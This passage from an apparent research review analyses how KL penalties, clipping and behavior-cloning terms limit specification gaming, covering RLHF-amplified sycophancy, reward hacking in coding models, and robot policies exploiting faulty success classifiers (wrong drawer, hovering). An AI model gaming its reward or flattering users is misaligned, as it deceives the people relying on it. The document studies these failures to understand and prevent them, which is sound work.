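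Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, approach the question mathematically. They ask what happens if training finds the exact best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its answers. Since the best policy is a reweighted version of the reference model, they can calculate exactly how this share changes:

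$$\Delta p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{Z}.$$

Here $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers that agree with the user, $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the average over its answers that correct the user, and $Z$ is the average over all its answers. As before, $R$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time and $m_{\text{agree}}$ is twice $m_{\text{correct}}$, the trained model agrees 33% of the time.

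A stronger KL penalty makes the change in sycophancy smaller. But if answers that agree with the user receive a higher reward on average, sycophancy still increases somewhat even under a very strong penalty. Under a weaker penalty, sycophancy can occasionally decrease instead, because a few answers with extremely high rewards dominate the averages.

Part of this result supports the case for pretraining. The change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so training amplifies agreement with false beliefs very little if the reference model almost never agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues write that this effectively eliminates the effect, but that holds only if the reward for agreeing isn't too large relative to the penalty.

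They also explain how the reward comes to favor agreement. The usual way of fitting a reward model converts the probability that people prefer one answer over another into a difference in reward. If people tend to prefer the agreeing answer, the reward model generally learns to score agreement more highly. A simple majority isn't enough, because a few comparisons that agreeing answers lose overwhelmingly can outweigh many narrow wins. In this account, even if the reward model predicts people's choices perfectly, as it may, the language model still earns a high score while failing to do what the designers wanted, so I would count it as specification gaming.

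### How often rewards favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such rewards are by adding user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to agree and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

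The correction received a higher average reward on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40% of them. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better.

These percentages are indirect evidence, because the formula depends on answers the reference model would write on its own, and the researchers told the model which kind of answer to write. Such instructions also change the style. An answer written to support the user may sound warmer or more confident, and the reward model may score it higher more for its tone than for its agreement. The researchers acknowledge this problem but didn't control for length or sentiment.

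They then tested whether the reward predicts behavior by applying best-of-n sampling to a different language model. As n increased, this model became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. An existing model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than it had been before reinforcement learning.

Neither test varied a KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling involves no training, and Shapira and colleagues don't state the penalty used for the PPO model. The claim that sycophancy can grow under a penalty therefore rests on the proof. I find the proof convincing for a model trained to the optimum, but it doesn't show how close a short training run gets to that optimum.

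The same condition can arise in robotics. The success classifier that accepted the wrong drawer more often than the right one also gave the unwanted behavior a higher average reward. If a pretrained policy sometimes opens the wrong drawer, a KL penalty would slow the growth of this error but not reverse it.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing such agreement. This requires a detector for agreement, and they warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. They have not tested the penalty in training. The equivalent for a robot would be to detect and penalize contact with the wrong drawer, which is easy in a simulator but requires another learned model on most physical robots.

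### Reasoning and coding models

Much of the recent discussion of reward hacking concerns models trained to solve math problems or write code. Their reward usually comes from a program that compares the final answer with the known solution or runs tests on the code.

GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, originally combined a KL penalty with PPO-style clipping (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2025). Setting the penalty to zero leaves only the clipping, which doesn't tie the policy to its starting point.

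Many developers have trained without a KL penalty. Lambert names Magistral, OpenReasonerZero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN as examples. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) also sets the penalty to zero to simplify training and cites three other papers from 2025 that did the same. But *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) keeps the penalty to limit drift and stabilize training, and *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) also includes it for stability. Readers therefore can't safely infer from the algorithm's name or the year whether a penalty was present.

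Lambert gives two reasons for dropping the KL penalty. First, training runs became longer, and a penalty would have kept the model from exploring as far as developers wanted. Second, the rewards became less prone to overoptimization. The second reason is sound when a program checks a numerical answer, but weaker for code, which can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted.

Even small additions to a checked reward can create exploits. Many developers give a model extra reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. *The CoT Encyclopedia* left this reward out because a model can earn it with a correctly formatted wrong answer.

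The main results differ a good deal in what they can say about a penalty:

| Evidence | KL penalty toward the starting model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, most runs | None | Gold score rose, then fell |
| Gao and colleagues, one experiment | Varied | Same gold score at a given divergence; policy settled earlier |
| DPO, as described by Lambert | Built into the loss | Still prone to overoptimization |
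| Shapira and colleagues, proof | Present | Sycophancy grows if the reward favors it |
| Shapira and colleagues, PPO model | Not stated | More sycophantic than before |
| *Right in the Right Way* | Present | Hacking rate above 96% |
| *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, strong penalty | Present | No hacking, but little learning |

Some language models have gamed their rewards despite a KL penalty, though there are fewer such cases than a list of all known reward hacking would suggest. The best empirical example is the experiment in *Right in the Right Way*.

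Hacking without a penalty still matters for robots because it shows that starting from human data is not enough to prevent hacking, which is evidence against relying on a pretrained action prior alone. The checked rewards in these experiments also resemble a simulator's success test more closely than a model of human preferences does, so the coding results may be the better comparison for robot policies trained in simulation without a penalty.

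### How robots differ

Defenders of pretraining can accept all this and reply that robots differ from language models in the number of attempts, the kind of reward and what the prior contains. Each difference is partly established and partly conjectured.

Physical robots currently train on far fewer attempts than language models, perhaps eighty in the experiments of Dong and colleagues. In an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) that Lambert reproduces, a language model's gains stopped carrying over to a separate reward model only after about 150,000 training samples. Lambert doesn't give the penalty, so I use the figure only for scale. He also mentions that the training run for Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model, lasted almost four weeks on 220 graphics processors.

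The difference is much smaller in simulation, where Wu and colleagues trained for about 768,000 steps. The idea that a few attempts are too few to find an exploit is also a conjecture, and whether it holds depends on how common the reward's errors are. In the question about holes and water, a weak proxy went from a correct answer to a wrong one somewhere between ten and a hundred samples. In RoboFuME's cloth-covering task, most rewards were given by mistake, so a robot could have found an error with little searching.

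The claim about rewards is true of some robots. A simulator's success test may leave things out, but it doesn't become less accurate when the policy behaves strangely. A learned reward model for a physical robot is much more like the proxies used in language-model training. It is trained on limited data, and fine-tuning can lead the policy into situations where the reward model's scores are wrong.

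The robot that only appeared to grasp an object is a counterexample to a conjecture defenders might offer, that physical success is harder to fake than a good answer. Gao and colleagues mention that robot in a footnote as an example of human labelers being fooled. Their experiment can't measure the effect of such errors because it defines the gold score as the truth. Their results may therefore understate the problem for any robot whose reward comes from people watching video.

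The demonstrations that shape a robot's prior are narrower than the text language models learn from. They mostly show people completing tasks, while human text includes plenty of flattery and bluffing. Fine-tuning makes language models sycophantic by amplifying something the reference model already does. If a pretrained robot policy never does anything that its reward wrongly favors, fine-tuning has no comparable behavior to amplify.

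But that is a conjecture about policies, and the facts about demonstrations don't establish it. A policy trained only on successful demonstrations still makes mistakes, and some of them may earn reward. It is also unclear how many of the exploits seen in language models were already in their training data and how many the models discovered during reinforcement learning. If the models discovered most of these exploits, clean demonstrations would be less reassuring.

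Another difference from language models may make specification gaming harder to prevent in robots. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the model answers each prompt once, and its answer doesn't affect the next prompt. A robot's action changes what its camera sees next, so small changes in many actions can add up to a very different situation. Gao and colleagues warn that even in language models, a small but well-targeted change could substantially alter behavior at a small KL divergence. It is unclear whether robots are more exposed to this, because an odd movement may also make the robot drop the object and earn no reward.

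## Which constraints robot fine-tuning methods actually apply

Both sides assume that something keeps a robot policy near its starting point during reward training. Defenders of pretraining rely on a penalty for moving away from that point, and the analogy with language models is closest if it is a KL penalty. But few of the main VLA methods from 2025 and 2026 appear to use one, and several limit only how fast the policy moves away.

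### How each constraint works

A KL penalty depends only on how far the current policy is from the starting policy. A policy ten nats away receives the same penalty per episode whether it got there in ten updates or a thousand. To compute the penalty, developers have to keep a copy of the starting policy in memory, and they need action probabilities, which are harder to get from diffusion and flow-matching decoders.

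A behavior-cloning term anchors the policy to the demonstrations by penalizing it for making demonstrated actions less probable. It penalizes making other actions more probable only indirectly. Suppose that, in some situation from the demonstrations, a policy comes to use an exploit in half its attempts, when the starting policy used it once in a million. The behavior-cloning loss rises by about 0.7 nats, and it would rise by nearly the same amount if the starting policy had used the exploit once in a hundred attempts. The KL divergence from the starting policy is about 6.2 nats for the rarer exploit and 1.6 for the more common one. A behavior-cloning term is therefore much less sensitive to how improbable a new behavior was under the starting policy.

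Latent-noise steering (DSRL) restricts the robot to actions that the frozen decoder can generate from some noise input, but it doesn't limit how often the robot takes each one. Even if ordinary sampling would produce an unusual motion only once in ten thousand attempts, the network that selects the noise can produce it every time.

Other methods, such as DICE-RL, freeze the policy and add a small learned correction to its actions. These methods usually limit the size of the correction, but a few centimeters may be enough to move a gripper from one drawer handle to the next. The freezing can also be temporary. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called PLD that trains corrections around a frozen VLA policy, then fine-tunes the policy on trajectories collected with those corrections applied. An exploit that began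 as a correction could therefore end up in the VLA policy.

A trust region limits how far each update moves the policy, but not how far the policy can move from its starting point over many updates. With PPO's usual clipping range, the incentive to make an action more probable disappears once the action is 1.2 times as probable as before the update. The next update applies the same limit relative to the new policy, so the increases can compound. An action that the starting policy takes one time in a million could become almost certain after 76 updates, because $1.2^{76}$ is about a million.

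In real training, the policy may not try the action for many updates, and a single update can overshoot the range because clipping is not a strict cap. Clipping also usually applies to each action separately, while a robot performs both its tasks and its exploits through sequences of actions. If 50 improbable actions in a row each become 1.2 times as probable in one update, the whole sequence becomes about 9,000 times as probable.

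Some methods use the trust region as their only explicit constraint, or have none at all. Their developers may still use a low learning rate or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network's original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Both restrict how training changes the network, but neither sets a limit on how far its behavior can change.

### What the main methods use

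*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of OpenVLA using GRPO with clipping but no KL penalty. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (Yi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents FPO++, which uses differences in the training loss in place of the action probabilities that flow-matching policies lack. The only constraint in its objective is also a trust region.

Two other methods continue imitation learning during reward training. RL-Co (Shi and colleagues) trains the policy in a simulator, with a behavior-cloning term that keeps the policy close to demonstrations from the physical robot. *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) applies behavior cloning to a set of demonstrations that grows during training.

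Some entries in the table below come from other researchers' descriptions of a method. The description of π-RL comes from *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares π-RL with the paper's own system, SyVLA.

| Method | Constraint during reward training | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleVLA-RL | Clipping; KL penalty removed | Li and colleagues |
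| PPO on OpenVLA | Clipping and LoRA; no imitation stage | Liu and colleagues |
| π-RL | Mainly clipping | Wang, Wang and colleagues |
| FPO++, when fine-tuning manipulation policies | Clipping | Yi and colleagues |
| RL-Co | Behavior-cloning term on real demonstrations | Shi and colleagues |
| Action-chunked PPO with self behavior cloning | Clipping and a behavior-cloning term on a growing set | Wang, Xiang and colleagues |
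| DSRL | Frozen decoder with trained input noise | Shi and colleagues |
| π*0.6 | Offline learning from the robot's experience and expert corrections | Wang, Wang and colleagues; Shi and colleagues |
| ConRFT | Human interventions during training | Liu and colleagues |

The entries for π*0.6 and ConRFT are the least informative. They describe corrections and interventions, which influence which behavior a policy learns from, but they are too short to show whether the training objective also contains an anchor.

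No entry includes a KL penalty toward the starting policy, though some other robotics methods, such as FDPP, do use one. Language-model experiments that tested this penalty have limited relevance to a policy trained with clipping alone. The lack of a penalty also weakens the first position, because its third premise, that training discourages departure from the starting policy, seems not to hold for about half of these methods.

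### Why researchers add constraints

Researchers mostly add constraints because training is otherwise unstable. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained Octo-small, a compact VLA policy, on ten simulated tasks such as opening a door and inserting a peg. Supervised training on ten demonstrations per task gave an average success rate of 70%. Plain PPO reached 24% and never succeeded on five tasks, including closing a window, which the supervised policy did every time. The full method reached 93%, compared with 89% for supervised training on 100 demonstrations per task.

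The gap between 24% and 93% is probably not all due to behavior cloning, because the method also groups actions into chunks. On a pushing task, removing the chunks cut success from 77% to about 40%. On the same task, reward training improved the policy only marginally when the anchor set was fixed at the original ten demonstrations. The large gains came when the set also included the policy's own successes.

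This moving anchor helps learning but protects only weakly against gaming. An attempt enters the set if it succeeds and takes no longer than the longest expert demonstration. If the success signal is wrong, an exploit, especially a quick one, can meet both conditions, and the behavior-cloning term will then pull the policy toward it. Wang, Xiang and colleagues don't report this problem in their simulated tasks with sparse rewards, but it could occur with a learned success classifier.

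Wang, Wang and colleagues ran into instability on a physical robot that folded shirts. They mixed the robot's own attempts with expert actions from similar-looking situations and treated every expert action as better than expected. They acknowledge that, for the expert data, this is equivalent to making the expert's actions more probable, though they don't call it a behavior-cloning loss.

With 14 trials per policy, the reported rates correspond to 12 successes for the full method, 10 without reinforcement learning, and 3 with reinforcement learning but no expert data. A single update without expert data could be enough to introduce undesirable behavior. Specification gaming is unlikely to explain the low success rate without expert data, because a person watched the robot and entered the reward by hand. Noisy updates to a very large network can ruin a policy even when the reward is correct.

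They also tried SimpleVLA-RL on the shirts, where it succeeded in 5 of 14 trials and training sometimes broke down. They attribute this to the missing KL penalty, but they also note that SimpleVLA-RL doesn't officially support flow-matching policies like theirs, which could explain the result equally well. π-RL does support them and succeeded in 10 of 14 trials, although it too relies mainly on clipping, so the missing penalty is at most part of the explanation. With π-RL, however, the robot often collided with the table, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the noise π-RL adds for exploration.

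Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test of the penalty in *ExT*. Their policy controls an excavator and has about 25 million parameters, far fewer than a VLA policy. They pretrained it on demonstrations of digging, dumping and moving the arm. They then used PPO in simulation to adapt its digging to new terrain, new soil and a new shovel, with and without a KL penalty toward the pretrained policy.

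Without the penalty, the policy became much less accurate at moving the arm, a task it was no longer practicing. The penalty reduced this forgetting and changed the policy's digging success in the three new conditions by only −0.6, −0.4 and +1.3 percentage points.

A penalty that hardly affects what a policy learns from a good reward may also hardly affect what it learns from a bad one, so this result doesn't show that the penalty limits gaming without hindering useful learning. The penalty could still restrain an exploit more than the desired adjustment if the exploit lies much farther from the pretrained behavior. A new way of digging in loose soil is presumably a small change, but the experiment included no exploit to compare it with.

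Shi and colleagues included a behavior-cloning term in RL-Co because training in a simulator can make a policy worse at handling real camera images. The term keeps the policy imitating 20 to 50 demonstrations per task from the physical robot. With OpenVLA, RL-Co averaged 64% success on four physical tasks, compared with 40% for supervised training on the same real and simulated demonstrations. With π0.5, it averaged 66%, compared with 46%. These gains come from the whole reward-training stage, so they don't measure the behavior-cloning term's contribution.

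The arrangement could also limit the harm if the policy learned to exploit the simulator's physics, because the behavior-cloning term would still favor the demonstrated actions on real images. This protection would be weakest in real situations that the few dozen demonstrations don't cover, where the policy might act on what it learned in simulation.

### Why researchers drop them

Li and colleagues removed the KL penalty because it takes memory and time and could keep the policy from exploring new behavior. They observe that VLA policies tend to settle on a narrow set of solutions because the demonstrations they learn from are so similar. In their view, this narrowness makes reinforcement learning less efficient, while defenders of pretraining regard it as protection.

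They therefore also loosened the other limits. They let an action become 1.28 times as probable, instead of 1.2 times, before clipping takes effect. They also raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6, which makes unlikely actions more common during practice. In a choice between two actions, the higher temperature raises a probability of 1% to about 5%, and one in a million to about one in 5,600. Training may therefore include behaviors that the pretrained policy would almost never produce at its normal temperature.

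With only one demonstration per task, reward training raised success on a set of long simulated tasks from 17.1% to 91.7%. The starting policy failed about five times out of six, which made it a poor reference for the fine-tuned policy to stay close to. The reward was a success test in the simulator, so Li and colleagues had less reason to worry about reward errors than they would have had with a learned reward. Still, their policy learned to push objects in a way that the demonstrations didn't contain.

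Liu and colleagues also found that OpenVLA learned well from PPO without any imitation during reward training. This result seems to conflict with the failures of plain PPO on Octo-small and on the shirt-folding robot. The amount and quality of the training signal may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues trained in simulation for about 42 hours on one graphics processor and shared most of the network between the policy and the critic, whereas the shirt-folding robot had at most 200 attempts per task. If constraints mainly help by limiting the damage from noisy updates, developers with plenty of simulated data have little reason to keep them.

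A behavior-cloning term trains the policy to imitate a fixed set of demonstrations. Wang, Xiang and colleagues warn that this term can become harmful once the policy outperforms its demonstrators. Their policy found shorter routes than those in the demonstrations, such as moving straight to a window handle instead of first raising the arm.

Researchers rarely choose these constraints with specification gaming in mind. RoboFuME is an exception, crediting its behavior-cloning term with limiting the exploitation of false positives. In the other papers, the stated concerns are forgetting, instability, memory and exploration, and the reward is often a simulator's success test or a person's judgment. A penalty weighted to prevent forgetting may be too weak, or of the wrong kind, for a policy trained on an unreliable reward.

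FPO++ is one of the few cases where gaming affected advice about a constraint. Yi and colleagues compared ordinary clipping with a stricter trust region that resists large reductions in the probability of actions that did worse than expected. On a simulated lifting task that rewarded partial progress, ordinary clipping reached 81% success and the stricter version reached 28%. The stricter version still earned a relatively high reward because the robot had learned to grasp the object and hover, which collected partial reward without completing the lift.

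The policy's action network started from random weights in this experiment, so the result doesn't test a pretrained action prior. It does show that a tighter limit on updates is not necessarily safer. The stricter trust region may have made it harder for the policy to unlearn hovering. Yi and colleagues recommend caution with that trust region when a policy can exploit the partial rewards. They used ordinary clipping to fine-tune pretrained manipulation policies, where it also worked better.

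### Whether reinforcement learning stays close on its own

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to keep policies near their starting point even without a penalty. If so, the lack of a penalty would matter less. They found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did at similar performance on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original policies, measured on the new task.

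Their explanation concerns on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from attempts by its current version. Many policies can solve a new task, and they argue that on-policy training favors the ones closest to the original, whereas supervised training can end up arbitrarily far from it. They report supporting experiments with language models and robotic foundation models, and give a theoretical justification.

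Lambert gives the intuition that a policy samples only outputs to which it already assigns some probability, so each update stays near the current distribution. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting to on-policy data rather than to a KL penalty. Supervised training on data from the initial policy alone did not reproduce the benefit, but refreshing the data every epoch could be enough. Because the current policy changes with each update, this mechanism does not limit how far the policy moves in total.

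This tendency can't replace a penalty in every robot. In the excavator experiment, the policy lost much of its accuracy at moving the arm when it trained without the penalty, even though PPO is an on-policy method. Shenfeld and colleagues claim only that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training, so this result doesn't contradict them. Raising the sampling temperature, as SimpleVLA-RL does, probably weakens the effect too, because the policy then makes more attempts that it would otherwise rarely make. The argument also doesn't cover methods such as π*0.6 that learn offline from recorded experience.

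A more basic difficulty with specification gaming is that training can only find the nearest policy that earns a high reward, and that policy may not do the task if the reward is wrong. Suppose a pretrained policy opens the right drawer in 40% of attempts and the wrong one in 10%, and a faulty classifier rewards both. The closest policy that always earns the reward keeps the two in the same proportion, so it opens the wrong drawer in 20% of attempts, up from 10%. This policy is about 0.7 nats from the starting policy, whereas one that always opens the right drawer is at least 0.9 nats away.

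## How much specification gaming a KL penalty permits

In the wrong-drawer example, the policy closest to the starting policy that always earned the reward chose the right and wrong drawers in their original proportion. More generally, the best policy under a KL penalty is a reweighted version of the starting policy, so how often an exploit eventually occurs depends on how often the starting policy performs it, how much reward it earns, and the weight β of the penalty. Few VLA methods use such a penalty, but the calculation shows what they would gain by adding one.

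### The best policy under the penalty

Let $\tau$ stand for a trajectory, the whole sequence of observations and actions in an episode, and $R(\tau)$ for its proxy reward. Take the starting policy's probability of each trajectory, multiply it by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}.$$

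Researchers call this reweighting an exponential tilt, and $Z$ is the rescaling constant. Solving the formula for $R$ and substituting it into the training objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \ln Z$ is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so no policy does better than $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for whole trajectories.

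Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilt as an update of beliefs. The starting policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. When β is small, the evidence has a large effect on the posterior. This view separates two possible failures. The reward can be bad, which makes the target distribution bad, or training can fail to reach the target. A KL penalty limits how strongly the policy responds to a misleading reward but doesn't correct the reward.

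Korbak and colleagues justify the KL penalty mainly as a way to preserve the variety of the original model, not as a defense against gaming. Without the penalty, the language model that maximizes reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect. Variety matters less for a robot, since one reliable way of opening a drawer may be all its owner needs.

When a classifier accepts or rejects each episode, the best policy under the KL penalty as β approaches zero is the starting policy with all rejected episodes removed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) similarly treats fine-tuning with a KL penalty as a way of conditioning a pretrained model. The filtered policy's success rate equals the classifier's precision on the starting policy's episodes, which a developer can measure before training. If 80% of the accepted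 episodes are real successes, the filtered policy succeeds 80% of the time. Training without a penalty doesn't guarantee this rate, because nothing in its objective preserves the proportions among the accepted episodes.

### How a reward advantage changes the odds

Suppose an exploit earns $D$ more reward than everything else the policy might do, and all other episodes earn the same. The starting policy performs the exploit with probability $e$, its base rate. Under the best policy, the probability $p$ satisfies

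$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{e}{1-e}\; e^{D/\beta}.$$

For a given advantage and penalty weight β, fine-tuning multiplies the exploit's odds by the same factor, whatever its base rate. With an advantage of 1, an exploit with a base rate of one in a million reaches 90% at a β of about 0.06. An exploit with a base rate of 14% reaches 90% at a β of about 0.25, so keeping it below that level takes a penalty about four times as strong.

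For a rare exploit, the best policy can change abruptly as the penalty weakens. In the one-in-a-million case, it uses the exploit in about 2% of episodes at a β of 0.1 and in 99.8% at a β of 0.05. A developer who halves the penalty because the policy is learning too slowly could therefore go from almost no gaming to gaming in almost every episode. Training may not reach this optimum, particularly if the policy never tries the exploit.

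The assumption that the exploit outscores everything else is strong. Suppose the starting policy succeeds in 17% of episodes, and the classifier gives real successes and the exploit the same score. The tilt then raises the probability of both by the same factor, so a one-in-a-million exploit never exceeds about six in a million, however weak the penalty. If the exploit scored 0.2 higher than a success, it would become more common than success only if β were below about 0.017. This supports the case for pretraining if training includes the penalty and the starting policy already succeeds fairly often. If the starting policy never succeeds, the only alternatives to the exploit are failures, which score lower.

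Rewards that accumulate over an episode are more dangerous. A robot that earns an extra 0.1 at each of 75 decisions, perhaps by hovering with an object in its gripper, has an advantage of 7.5. A one-in-a-million exploit of this kind would reach 90% probability at a β of about 0.47. Changing the length of an episode or the scale of the reward therefore also changes the effective strength of the penalty.

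### The smallest divergence an exploit needs

The same two probabilities give a lower limit on how far the policy must move. Sort episodes into those that contain the exploit and those that don't. The total divergence consists of the change in the shares of these two groups, plus any change within each group. Changes within a group can't make the total smaller, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; p \ln\frac{p}{e} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-e}.$$

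The table applies this bound to several exploits. Its last column gives the β at which the tilt produces the final rate when the exploit has an advantage of 1.

| Base rate | Final rate | Minimum divergence per episode | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 12.1 nats | 0.06 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 8.0 nats | 0.09 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 3.8 nats | 0.15 |
| 14% | 90% | 1.5 nats | 0.25 |
| 14% | 25% | 0.04 nats | 1.4 |

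The last row matches the increase in wrong-drawer openings that Luo and colleagues measured after training on a learned reward. That increase requires about 1/290 as much divergence as the rare exploit in the first row, so a limit that rules out the exploit can easily allow the increase in wrong-drawer openings.

The bound also shows that a limit on total divergence guarantees little. Raising success from 17% to 90% takes at least 1.3 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could instead raise the rate of an exploit from one in a million episodes to about 12%. To guarantee a rate below 1%, the developer would have to keep the total divergence under about 0.08 nats, which would also prevent most useful learning. Within the limit, the reward determines whether the policy shifts toward the task or the exploit.

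A policy can attain the bound only if it makes every trajectory containing the exploit more probable by one common factor and every other trajectory less probable by another. It does this by changing the probabilities of individual actions. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa et al., 2025) states the tilt for a single decision, where each action's probability changes according to that action's own reward. A robot's first movement usually earns no reward, so its weight has to reflect the rewards of the trajectories that could follow. If the physics is deterministic, the right weight is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the trajectories the starting policy would produce after that movement.

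Randomness in the environment can make the KL divergence needed for an exploit larger than the bound. Suppose a certain movement makes an object slip into a rewarded position half the time, and the starting policy tries this movement in two of every million episodes, so its base rate for the exploit is one in a million. The bound for raising this rate to 50% is 6.2 nats, but the policy can reach 50% only by always trying the movement, which requires 13.1 nats. It can never exceed 50% because it can't control whether the object slips. Limits on what the network can represent raise the required divergence further.

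### How divergence adds up over an episode

The divergence of an episode is the sum of the divergences at its decisions, averaged over the situations the trained policy reaches:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\right].$$

Here $h_t$ is everything the policy has observed and done before decision $t$, and $T$ is the number of decisions. The environment's randomness cancels because the environment responds in the same way to both policies.

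If an episode has 75 decisions, the 12.1 nats for the rarest exploit average 0.16 nats per decision. Raising one action's probability from 50% to 78% produces about the same divergence. A developer who watches only the average per decision could easily overlook a change this small.

Some training code might penalize the average divergence per decision instead of the total. Over 75 decisions, a β of 1 on the average is equivalent to a β of 0.013 on the total, far below the 0.06 at which the rarest exploit becomes dominant. Two developers who report the same β may therefore be using penalties of very different strengths.

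Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a language model need not spread its KL divergence evenly. They fine-tuned Mixtral, an open model, to play a teacher, while an unmodified copy played the student. The reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. They had first tried an ordinary fixed penalty but couldn't tune it, because either a high-scoring strategy outweighed the penalty or the policy never learned much. The tilt's switch-like behavior may explain this difficulty.

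They then built a hard limit into the policy that capped its total divergence from the unmodified model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also fell silent, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. With the 10-nat limit, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the unmodified model's conversations to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

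Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. After several empty replies, the unmodified model also tends to predict another one, so staying silent adds almost no divergence. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the limit, the divergence per token fell, but silence remained about as frequent under the 10-nat limit and became more frequent under the 20-nat limit. They advise developers to track the total divergence.

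A robot could benefit from the same effect. Once its gripper has reached the wrong handle, the starting policy would probably pull it anyway. Most of the KL penalty would then come from the approach, and the competent movement that follows would add almost none.

### When the reference policy is uncertain

The calculations so far measure distance from the pretrained policy, but developers trust the demonstrators. Suppose a demonstrator never opens the wrong drawer, and a policy trained to imitate them opens it in 1% of episodes. A fine-tuned policy that also opens it in 1% of episodes can have zero divergence from the pretrained policy and infinite divergence from the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that two policies can each be close to a third and still be arbitrarily far from each other.

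The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behavior and gives shorter explanations more weight. Any explanation that fits the data can be altered by adding an instruction to start maximizing the reward after some event that has never happened. Until the event occurs, the altered explanation makes the same predictions as the original, so no amount of demonstration data can lower its weight relative to the original. If the added code is short, the imitator must assign noticeable probability to reward-maximizing behavior after the event. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that behavior with only a limited increase in KL divergence.

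The theorem guarantees that, for any event that has never happened before, some nearly reward-maximizing policy satisfies this limit. The limit depends on how much code it takes to describe the reward, the event and a quantity linking the target reward to the imitator's predictions. It doesn't depend directly on the number of demonstrations or the length of the episode. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

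The theorem is a weak numerical warning for today's robots. Each additional bit of code allows up to 0.7 nats, so even a 500-bit addition gives a limit of about 350 nats. That is almost thirty times what the one-in-a-million exploit needs, so a penalty could rule out a great deal of gaming at KL values far below those where the theorem applies. The idealized imitator is also impossible to compute, and VLA policies don't weigh explanations the way it does.

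An imitator that can't predict what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation has to spread its probability over many actions, including some the person would never take. A KL penalty only partly discourages the fine-tuned policy from taking those actions. The silent teacher is an example. Its policy stayed within 10 nats of the base model, yet Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain such persistent silence. VLA policies may instead be overconfident in unfamiliar scenes, in which case the penalty would keep the fine-tuned policy close to arbitrary behavior, which is no safer.

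Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It considers a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrator's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Where the explanations disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the set contains the true explanation, a policy diverges from this imitator at least as much as it diverges from the demonstrator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues don't know how to compute the imitator efficiently. They suggest an ensemble of models as a possible step, but hesitate to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

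### When reward errors have heavy tails

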